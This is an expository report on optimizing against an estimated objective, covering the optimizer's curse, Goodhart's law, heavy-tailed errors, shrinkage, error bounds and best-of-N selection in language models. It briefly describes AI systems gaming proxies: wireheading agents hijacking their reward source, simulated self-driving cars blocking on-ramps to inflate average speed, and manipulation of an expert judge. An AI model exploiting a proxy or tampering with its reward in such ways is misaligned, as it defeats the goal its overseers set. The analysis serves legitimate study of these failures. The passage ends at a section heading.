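# Optimizing an approximate objective and exploiting its errors

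## What it means to optimize a goal that can only be estimated

To optimize is to search a set of options for the one that scores highest on some objective. Often the searcher can't compute the objective for every option, although textbooks usually assume they can. The computation may take too long, or no procedure for it may exist. A person, company or machine then ranks the options by an estimate that is easier to compute and picks the top one. Because the estimate contains errors, the search can find options whose value is greatly overestimated instead of options whose value is high. Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers have studied this problem, largely separately and under different names.

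Someone booking a flat for a week's holiday wants to enjoy the week, but can judge each flat only by its photographs, price and a few reviews. Their enjoyment, U, is the *true objective*, and their impression of the listing, Û (read "U-hat"), is the *estimate*. The *error* for any flat is Û minus U. Suppose one flat deserves 7 out of 10 and looks like a 7, while another deserves 5 but looks like an 8 because it was photographed with a wide-angle lens. The second flat has an error of +3, an *overestimate*. Anyone who chooses by impression will book it and end up 2 points worse off than if they had booked the first. That loss is the *regret*, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option they took.

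In symbols, the searcher wants the option x with the highest U(x) but picks the one with the highest

Û(x) = U(x) + error(x).

An option can rank first because its true value is high or because the estimate's error inflates its score, and the ranking alone does not show which. Errors do harm only when they change the order. If every flat looked 3 points better than it was, the searcher would be disappointed on arrival but would still have booked the right one.

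*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes most optimization as choosing an option that scores highly on a function defined over a space of options. This report examines the problems that arise when the agent has to use a different function from the one it cares about.

### Why an agent would use an estimate

The mildest reason is that measuring the goal takes too long. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, give the example of a car-crash simulation that may take twenty hours. Running it on a thousand body designs, one after another, would take more than two years. Engineers instead run the simulation on a few designs, fit a smooth curve or surface through the results, and search the surface, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Here U is the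 safety score from the simulation and Û is the height of the surface. A fast model that stands in for a slow one is called a *surrogate model*.

Jones and colleagues point out that the simulation is deterministic, so the same design always gets the same score, and any gap between such a surface and the simulation comes from something the surface leaves out, not from random noise. Two similar designs will therefore have similar errors, and their paper's model assumes that the correlation between errors fades as designs grow further apart. The surface matches the known result at each design the engineers have already simulated, so the error there is zero. Far from all of those designs, the prediction returns to roughly the overall average, and its uncertainty rises to roughly the full spread of the function.

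An overestimate usually affects a whole neighbourhood of designs rather than a single one, so checking nearby points on the surface doesn't reveal the error. A peak that is highest on the surface but not in the simulation is called a *false optimum*.

(The simulation is of course itself a stand-in for crashing real cars. Which quantity counts as U depends on what the agent is supposed to maximize, and in this example it is the simulated score.)

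A second reason is that the objective may be computable in principle but not in practice. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) observes that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, since a program could expand the entire tree of possible games. Every position therefore has a true value under perfect play. But the tree is far too large for any real computer, so chess programs search some moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

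Finally, the objective may be uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the true value of every option, however long it runs. The standard source of such objectives is the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible program, so an objective whose value depends on whether arbitrary programs stop is also uncomputable.

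### Three goals that no machine evaluates directly

Several of the most precise proposals for what an ideal AI should pursue give it a goal it cannot compute, because their designers prioritized precision and left the question of how to compute the goal for later.

**AIXI** is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it considers a vast class of them, essentially every environment that a program could generate. Each environment ν gets a weight w(ν), and simpler environments, those with shorter programs, get exponentially more. The weighted sum of all their predictions,

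ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν,

is the agent's forecast of what will follow from its actions. The value of an action is the total future reward, with later rewards usually discounted, that the agent expects under ξ if it takes that action and then continues optimally. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so this expected total plays the role of U.

No machine can compute AIXI, because its sum runs over infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without producing another observation, and no general method identifies them all. Versions of AIXI differ in their degree of uncomputability. *Embedded Agency* points out that AIXI is uncomputable even though the environments it reasons about are computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same obstacle for the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence for which AIXI sets the upper limit, but notes that approximate algorithms suggest the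 score can improve with more computation and data.

The model does not require rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, subject to a continuity condition. Without that condition, some goals have no best policy. For example, if an agent must eventually press a button but pressing it one step later is always better, then any plan that presses it can be improved by waiting one more step. Even a perfect estimate would not fix this, because the problem is in the goal itself.

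**Indirect normativity** is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would work out what the goal should be, instead of listing what is valuable. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turns the idea into a definition. The definition starts with a mathematical model of one particular person, which a comment under *What is paul-boxing?* describes as the simplest model that fits the person's observed inputs and outputs. It then places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer, where they can make themselves comfortable, create colleagues, and think for as long as they like about what should happen. The process ends by outputting a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. The people inside may simulate the AI and set the number according to how it behaves.

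Nobody could run this process, because it includes a computer with no limits. In the discussion of his summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano considers a safeguard that stops any program the person starts after, say, a million years. He wants it to be optional, because the person should ultimately be free to run calculations of any length. The person could therefore accidentally start one that never ends, and he sees no complete protection against this. If everything does finish, U is computable in principle but not in practice. The AI would have to reason about the output without producing it, much as a person can predict that a thoughtful friend would condemn torture without simulating the friend's brain. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution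 to the problem of controlling AI.

**QACI**, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", comes from Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organization, and also defines a goal through human reflection. A person's computer holds a large file, the *question*, and later holds the person's *answer*. The goal refers to a counterfactual answer, the one the person would have given if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's actions. The answer can be a mathematical expression that contains further questions of the same kind, so the reflection can continue through many rounds.

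The hard part is expressing this without words like "computer" or "person", which have no mathematical definition. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, avoids such words by summing over possible starting states of a universe, with more weight on simpler ones. Within each universe, it sums over programs that could locate the question file in the state of the world and replace it with another. The result is a score for each action the AI could take. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each requires following a universe through its history, including whatever the person in it does. The definition also includes a function that generates a signature for marking answers, which by design must take too much computation for the AI to evaluate by any trick, so the AI can only make what Leake and Persson call "a high-expected-score guess".

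Orthogonal separates the task of specifying a goal that an oracle with unlimited computation would pursue well from the task of building a limited AI that can act on that goal satisfactorily. People disagree about whether a limited AI would handle such a goal well, and *The formal goal is a pointer* holds that "it's not computable" is no objection to QACI.

### Three situations

What an agent can do about its errors depends on what access it has to U. Three situations recur in what follows.

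- *The agent can test U at a cost.* The crash engineers are in this position. They can spend twenty hours on any design the surface recommends and find out what it is really worth. The difficulty is deciding which tests are worth the money.
- *The agent can never test U but can refine Û.* This is the position of an agent with AIXI's objective, if the version it uses allows any approach by finite computation. Leike and Hutter describe the relevant tool, an *anytime algorithm*: a program that can stop at any moment with a provisional answer, and whose answers approach the correct one if it runs long enough. Nobody knows how long that is. For the utility-based version of AIXI, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives conditions under which an agent can approximate the optimal value by working through more and more policies and keeping the best value found so far. The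 estimate climbs toward the truth from below, but at no point does the agent learn how far it still has to go.
- *The agent must act on Û as it stands.* The holidaymaker who has to book tonight is here, and so is an engineering team that has spent its simulation budget. All that remains is to choose how to use a flawed estimate.

The boundaries are not always clear. An AI pursuing indirect normativity could ask living people what they think. Their answers would be evidence about U but not a test of it, because U is defined by what a person would conclude after a reflection that never takes place.

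### Two problems that look similar

An agent can also fail because someone specified its goal incorrectly. If the manufacturer scores designs only by the driver's safety and forgets pedestrians, a perfect search with unlimited simulation will still produce a bad car. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the main obstacles to giving an AI the right values. More computation doesn't help with this problem, because it only finds the best option by the wrong standard. It can help when the goal is right but the estimate is poor, and then the agent has its own reason to want a better estimate.

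The other failure is tampering with the scoring device. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning. In AI the usual term is *wireheading*. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* attributes the risk to agents whose only goal is to maximize reward, since they may hijack its source, and contrasts them with agents whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. The second kind of agent can still choose badly because it misjudges which states its actions will bring about, or how valuable they are. In the problem examined here, the search goes wrong because the estimate is too high in some places, even if the written goal is exactly right and the scoring is untouched.

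### Goodhart's law

Much of the writing on these failures, in AI and elsewhere, refers to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large errors are.

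Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four forms by mechanism. Causal Goodhart involves an intervention that changes how the measure and the goal are related, and adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The other two forms need only an imperfect estimate and a search. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high estimate also selects for a high error. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets some who are tall but play poorly. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches options so different from those on which the estimate was known to work that the old relationship between estimate and goal no longer holds.

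## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

Regressional Goodhart occurs even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a company asks its analysts to value ten possible projects and funds the one with the highest valuation. The valuations contain errors, but the errors for any given project average out to zero. Over many such decisions, the funded projects will still be worth less on average than the analysts predicted.

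James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) finds everyday cases in supermarket queues that move more slowly than expected and second dates that are less exciting than the first. Smith and Winkler defined an option's true value as the figure an analysis would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, and contrasted it with the estimate from a $50,000 consulting study. An agent that lacks the resources to compute U also has to rely on an estimate.

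### The proof

An estimate is *unbiased* if its error averages zero for each option. Let b be the option that is truly best, and c the option with the highest estimate, which the agent chooses. The proof that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives fits on one line:

Û(c) − U(c) ≥ Û(c) − U(b) ≥ Û(b) − U(b).

The first step holds because b is truly best, so subtracting U(b) leaves no more than subtracting U(c). The second holds because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error in b's estimate, which averages zero because which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side is the error in the chosen option's estimate, which is the agent's disappointment. Average disappointment therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than b.

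Even when each option's estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate tends to exceed that option's true value, because the errors help decide which option has the highest estimate. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution.

The same inequalities also show that, with unbiased estimates, the average regret, U(b) − U(c), is never larger than the average disappointment. Subtracting the regret from the disappointment leaves Û(c) − U(b), which averages at least zero by the second step.

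### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the agent's expected disappointment is also 0.85. This figure rises with the number of options, though each additional option adds less than the one before. It is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten in the pages that Ben-Haim reproduces, and about 2 with thirty according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

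Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options spaced evenly apart, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment look far too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, published the right figures:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
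|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Shared errors reduce the disappointment too. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.5. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be partly shared in practice. For example, the estimates for different ways of developing an oil field all depend on one guess about how much oil is there. Neighbouring car designs on a fitted surface also share errors, so a thousand similar designs provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances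 of an overestimate.

### Disappointment and loss

When all the options are worth the same, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because no other choice would have been better. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which may still be a good choice. Gelman and two colleagues had independently studied the same effect in decision trees in 2007. In these trees, a decision-maker learns which of several situations they are in, then picks one of two actions. Picking the action with the higher estimate makes sense in every situation, but averaging these higher estimates tends to overestimate the value of the whole tree.

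Overestimating the best option does harm when the agent reuses the estimate, for instance to decide whether to go ahead at all or how much to budget. A closely related effect in auctions is the *winner's curse*. The contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost and may lose money on it.

Errors can also cost the agent something directly, by changing which option wins. Take 100 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of them is worth about 2.5 on average. Now add independent normal errors, also with standard deviation 1. The variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest of them averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To find out how much of that is real, multiply the estimate by the true values' share of the total variance:

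E[U | Û] = Û × variance of U / (variance of U + variance of error).

Here real differences between the options account for half the variance in the estimates, so the option estimated at 3.5 is worth about 1.8. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, their variance would be 9 and that share would fall to one tenth.

| Standard deviation of the error | Highest estimate | True value of that option | Regret |
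|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Even in the last row, the agent does better than it would by choosing at random, which would give an average of 0. Since all the estimates are equally reliable, no other way of using them would beat picking the highest.

Searching more options still helps here, but only slightly. With 10,000 options instead of 100, and errors of standard deviation 3, the option the agent picks has an estimated value of about 12.2 and a true value of about 1.2. Compared with 100 options, the true value is 0.4 higher and the overestimate is almost 4 larger.

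### When some estimates are less reliable than others

Picking the highest estimate can be a bad rule when the agent understands some options better than others. Suppose ten options are each worth 1, and the agent knows them well, so the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Another 1,000 options are each worth 0, but the agent knows little about them, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.15 among the ten and about 3.2 among the thousand, so the agent would pick an option worth 0. Roughly 97 of the thousand will have estimates above 1.3, a level that a well-studied option could reach only with an error of three standard deviations.

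The agent will almost always choose a worthless option. It would do slightly better by choosing at random, which would give it a 1 in 101 chance of getting a good one.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* built an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The other nine each held 45, but their labels were off by the difference between two random numbers, which could be almost 20 in either direction. The highest label was 60, so anyone who chose by the labels got 45 coins instead of 50.

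Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the effect can be so strong that, beyond a certain point, a higher result is evidence of lower merit. *A normative theory of luck* explains that in some settings early success makes later success more likely, so early luck can overwhelm merit. The most extreme results tend to come from those settings. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) says the crucial assumption is that reliability varies enough between options, and worries that it does when donors compare cash transfers with research on AI safety. The commenter also wonders whether the effect would disappear if the decision-maker knew how reliable each estimate was. In the coin example it would, because anyone who knew how noisy the labels were could discount the 60.

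### Why rare, very large errors matter so much

The 100-option case was fairly benign because normal errors are rarely extreme. Fewer than 1 in 100 normally distributed values that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. Extremes are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, whose tail probabilities fall off more slowly than any exponential curve. A distribution that is not heavy-tailed, such as the normal, is called *light-tailed*.

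Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, compare the two under strong assumptions. They assume the error is statistically independent of the true value. They model optimization as conditioning, which means discarding every option whose estimate is below a threshold and picking at random from the rest. A higher threshold represents a harder search.

If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected option rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average over all options.

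An option with an estimate of 20 might have a true value of 10 and an error of 10, or a true value near 0 and an error of 20. If value and error both follow standard normal distributions, the likelihood of the first combination is proportional to e⁻¹⁰⁰ and that of the second to e⁻²⁰⁰. The even split is far more likely, so a high estimate signals a fairly high true value. Now suppose that the likelihood of a value or error of size x falls off only as e to the power −√x. The likelihood is then proportional to e⁻⁶·³ for the even split and e⁻⁴·⁵ for the single extreme, so the extreme is more likely. A very high estimate is now almost all value or almost all error, and nearly all such estimates come from whichever has the heavier tail. If the true value has the heavier tail, hard selection works very well.

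In the example that Thomas and Kwa plot, mild selection raises the expected true value, but harder selection gradually removes the gain. Under their independence assumption, selection cannot push the expected true value below the average. One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome no worse than the starting point. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant it as in "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill entirely while it learns another.

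An estimate that correlates closely with the goal can still have this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that at a correlation of 0.99, if the errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula allows much narrower selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate remains informative until the agent selects roughly one option in 50 billion.

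Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulate an industry of fifty firms, each with either high or low skill. A firm's performance equals its skill plus luck, which stays fixed for the firm's life. In every period the worst-performing 10% close and new firms replace them. With normally distributed luck, the share of high-skill firms keeps rising. With very heavy-tailed luck, the share rises at first, then falls back almost to its starting level of 50%, because only enormously lucky firms last that long.

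The decline disappears if every firm draws new luck each period, because a firm then has to pass many separate tests and can't get through them all on one huge stroke of luck. An agent that keeps computing the same flawed estimate doesn't get this benefit, because its error is the same every time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in AI training, even a penalty for straying from a base distribution can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. However, the reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed.

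### When the error depends on the true value

Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* criticized its independence assumption most, because it leaves out extremal Goodhart. One commenter points out that an expert may judge research proposals well until one contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and the resulting error would not behave like random noise. Thomas and Kwa accept that the assumption is strong. They made it to study regressional Goodhart, though they consider extremal Goodhart more important overall.

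Another comment gives an example in which light tails don't help. True values are normal with standard deviation 1. Errors are normal with standard deviation 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. If every option had errors like those in the middle band, hard selection would raise the true value without limit. But because the best options have no errors, nearly all the highest estimates belong to mediocre options. There are so many mediocre options that some get errors large enough to put their estimates above those of exceptional options. The expected true value therefore levels off at 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but selection still favours the upper end of the band.)

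*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* replaces independence with explicit forms of dependence. If true value and error are jointly normal with covariance k, the share in the earlier formula becomes

(variance of U + k) / (variance of U + variance of error + 2k).

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection still raises the goal without limit whenever the true values vary more than the errors. When the errors vary more, the share can be negative, even if the tails are light. For example, if the true values have a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 9, and their covariance is −2, the share is −1/6, so each extra point of estimate predicts a loss of a sixth of a point of true value. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which less valuable options tend to get larger overestimates and hard selection drives the goal to its minimum.

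### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The agent begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before it sees any estimates. It also needs an error model, which gives the probability of each estimate for any given true value. Bayes' rule combines the two into an updated, or *posterior*, distribution, and the agent chooses the option with the highest posterior mean,

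m(x) = E[U(x) | all the estimates].

In the normal case with independent errors, the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate:

m(x) = prior mean + w × (Û(x) − prior mean),

where w is the true values' share of the variance. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Among the 100 options it turns 3.5 into 1.8, and 7.9 into 0.8, which is what those options are worth on average. It leaves the order unchanged, since it shrinks all the estimates by the same factor. With unequal reliability the order can change. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 5 with an error of standard deviation 3 shrinks to 0.5. An estimate of 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.1 shrinks only to 0.99, and wins.

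The correction works because it averages over the right cases. An unbiased estimate is right on average among options with the same true value, but the agent doesn't know the true value. It knows the estimates, and the posterior mean is right on average among cases with the same estimates. Once the estimates are fixed, so is the agent's choice c, and the expected value of that choice is exactly m(c). Averaging over every set of estimates the agent might have received gives

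E[U(c) − m(c)] = 0.

If the prior and the error model are correct, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives an expected disappointment of zero, however many options there are. No other rule based on the same estimates can do better on average, because every other option has an equal or lower posterior mean.

Experimenters can also correct the winner's score without a prior, for example by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring it with the rest. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compare several such methods in *Valuing Winners* and find that none is always best. When the treatments differ greatly, the uncorrected average performs best, as would be expected from Smith and Winkler's table. When they are similar, splitting the data works better. These methods make the winner's score less biased but don't help experimenters choose a better treatment.

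### Where the prior comes from

Christian Smith, who used to lead the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the Bayesian remedy is usually impractical. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published by Coverage Critic, Smith accepts that it may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the results. But hardly anyone has rigorously measured what most charitable programmes achieve, and many causes are too new to have a record. Some people respond by treating every possibility as equally likely, or by using their intuition as the prior. Smith calls these "wrong-way reductions", tidy solutions that depend on something people don't have, and writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Smith would instead choose options that look good under several different models, and test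 those models where results come quickly.

The most persistent critic in the forum discussion replied that a Bayesian agent always has a prior, even if it doesn't write one down, and asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probability. Another reply was that Smith's alternative is also subject to the curse, because an agent that ranks options by how many models rate them highly will select the options that got lucky across models. That seems right, since the proof applies to any unbiased score, whether from a formula or a hunch. Using several models helps if their errors are at least partly independent, because the combined error is then smaller.

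A third commenter used coins to show how a wrong prior brings the curse back. Suppose an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 90% of the time. It also has 5,000 fair coins, but its prior for each treats every possible bias as equally likely. It flips each of these ten times. A coin that lands heads all ten times gets a posterior mean of 11/12, about 92%, and the chance that at least one of the 5,000 lands heads all ten times is over 99%. So the agent will almost certainly pick a fair coin over the 90% one, even though it followed Smith and Winkler's procedure exactly.

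The critic replied that this shows only that the agent has the wrong prior. That is true, but the commenter's point was that real priors are nearly always wrong to some degree.

With 5,000 coins, the agent could discover that its prior is wrong. The prior implies that ten heads should be as common as five, with each result appearing on one coin in eleven. In fact, about a quarter of the coins will show five heads, and only about one in a thousand will show ten. If the agent used a *hierarchical* model, which learns the prior from all the options together, it would conclude that nearly all these coins are fair and shrink its estimate for the lucky one back towards 50%. Gelman and his colleagues proposed this kind of model for decision trees.

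Even a hierarchical model needs an accurate figure for the size of the errors. The estimates of the 1,000 worthless options had a standard deviation of 1. An agent that correctly assumes its errors have a standard deviation of 1 can infer that the options hardly differ, and will shrink the highest estimate from 3.2 to nearly 0. An agent that assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 will attribute three quarters of the variance to real differences, shrink 3.2 only to 2.4, and choose a worthless option.

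To learn the size of its errors, the agent has to compare at least some estimates with true values or with independent estimates. Christian Smith's objection is strongest where nobody can make that comparison. For instance, GiveWell's case for treating parasitic worms depends on follow-ups to a single study of an unusual population. The objection is weaker as a reason to give up on discounting, because donors who can't calculate the right discount for such a programme still have good reason to discount it more than a programme with many trials behind it.

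## Which limits on the error protect the final choice

An agent can learn something about the size of its errors by comparing some of its estimates with the truth. If it learns that no error exceeds a certain size, its loss is limited no matter how long it searches. But if it learns only that the average error is small, a long enough search can still lead it to a terrible option.

### A limit that holds for every option

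Suppose the estimate for every option is within ε of its true value. This is a *uniform error bound*. Let b again be the truly best option and c the one with the highest estimate. Then

U(c) ≥ Û(c) − ε ≥ Û(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because c has the highest estimate. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε. If no flat looks more than 1 point better or worse than it is, the holidaymaker ends up at most 2 points below the best flat, however many listings they compare. The proof assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed or whether they are independent. Without further assumptions the guarantee can't be improved, because the agent can lose almost 2ε if it underestimates b by ε and overestimates c by ε.

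The same reasoning gives a slightly sharper result, which will be useful below:

regret ≤ error(c) − error(b).

For example, suppose an agent should add up all its future rewards but stops after 50 steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less with every step of delay. The omitted rewards add up to at most 0.9⁵⁰/0.1, or about 0.05, compared with a possible total of 10. If the agent computes the first 50 steps correctly, its estimates are never too high and never more than about 0.05 too low, so its regret is at most about 0.05, even though it never learns the true value of any plan.

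Estimates learned from examples rarely come with such a guarantee. A fitted surface can be far off wherever engineers have simulated no similar design. The ε in the proof is also the error of the estimate after fitting, and fitting a model to data can enlarge a small misfit between the model and the objective. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject uniform bounds as a description of the reward functions that AI developers use, because in many realistic cases the estimate is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

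### A small average error

Developers usually check a learned estimate by its average error on a set of test cases. Suppose there are a million designs. All but one are worth between 99 and 100, and their estimates are exactly right. The remaining design is worth 91, but its estimate is 101. The average error is 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001, and if the other values are evenly spread, the correlation between the estimates and the true values is 0.9994. An agent that looks at every design and picks the one with the highest estimate will still choose the one worth 91.

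The average counts every design equally, but the search ends at the same design every time. A shorter search would be much safer. Suppose the agent draws n designs at random and takes the one with the highest estimate. The absolute errors of the n draws add up, on average, to n times the average absolute error. The chosen design is one of the n, so its own error can't exceed that total:

E|error(c)| ≤ n × average |error|.

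The same limit applies to the agent's expected regret relative to the truly best of its n draws, because that regret depends on the errors of at most two draws.

With 100 draws, the limit in this example is 0.001. The expected error is almost exactly that, since the agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the bad design, which has an error of 10. With a million draws, repeats allowed, the limit is 10, but the agent has a 63% chance of drawing the bad design, so the expected error is 6.3.

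A more general bound covers other kinds of search. Let p(x) be the probability of option x under the *base distribution*, the one over which the average error is small. Let q(x) be the probability that the search ends at x. If q(x) is at most K times p(x) for every x, the expected error after the search is at most K times the average error. Choosing the best of n draws satisfies this with K = n, because an option can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it.

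A related bound uses the average squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ q·|error| = Σ (q/√p)·(√p·|error|) ≤ √(Σ q²/p) × √(Σ p·error²).

The sum Σ q²/p equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* of q from p. It is zero if the search leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the search concentrates on options that were rare to begin with. So

E|error(c)| ≤ √((1 + χ²) × average squared error).

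An exhaustive search of the million designs selects a single one, so 1 + χ² is a million. The average squared error is 0.0001, so the bound is √100 = 10, which is exactly the error of the chosen design. For the best of n draws, 1 + χ² is about n/2 if there are no ties. This bound is much tighter than the other one when errors are similar in size. If every error had size 1, it would limit the expected error after 100 draws to about 7, compared with 100 for the other bound.

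Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this reasoning to language models. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The bound on regret has one part that falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the N, and another, √(N × average squared error), that rises. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any N above a small minimum, the regret in some cases is about as large as the rising part, up to logarithmic factors. They warn that it may be impossible in practice to know the N at which more sampling starts to do harm, especially for an individual prompt.

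### Measuring the amount of search

These bounds measure search by how much more likely it makes each option, which can be very different from how many options the agent evaluates. Suppose a design has 100 switches, each of which adds its own amount to the estimate. An agent can find the top-ranked design in 101 evaluations by flipping the switches one at a time. A random draw would produce that design about 1 time in 10³⁰, so its q/p is about 10³⁰. If the search reaches an option that the base distribution never produces, the ratio is infinite and the average error provides no protection.

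AI researchers often measure search by the *KL divergence*, the average of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over the options where the search ends. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for the best of n draws, or 3.6 for 100 draws and 12.8 for a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values and shows that the true divergence levels off as n grows when there are few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, it can't exceed log 10, or 2.3, however many draws the agent takes.

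Because of the logarithm, a search can have a low KL divergence and still greatly increase the expected error. Suppose a search ends at the one bad design 1% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the expected error rises from 0.00001 to 0.1. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, which gives a bound of almost exactly 0.1.

The choice of which distribution the agent measures also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Because its objective includes the cost of insulin, the program gives slightly less than a standard policy would. Each dose looks close to normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often two policies reach each situation, not just how the policies act there. They prove that almost no measure based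 on actions alone can guarantee a result in general.

Their main theorem starts from the correlation r between the estimate and the true value under the base distribution. If gains are measured in standard deviations above the base average,

gain in U ≥ (gain in Û − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Applied to the best of n random draws, with r = 0.99 and normally distributed estimates, the formula gives these figures:

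| Draws | Gain in the estimate | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | −6.2 |

The last row is not a forecast, because if the errors were normal and independent of the true values, 10,000 draws would raise the true value by about 3.8. But a correlation of 0.99 also allows rare, huge errors, so after 10,000 draws it no longer rules out a disaster.

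One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total travel time, and the estimate is average speed. When the cars imitate human drivers, higher average speed goes with lower total travel time. Cars trained to maximize average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behavior had almost no effect on the original correlation.

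### Which errors do harm

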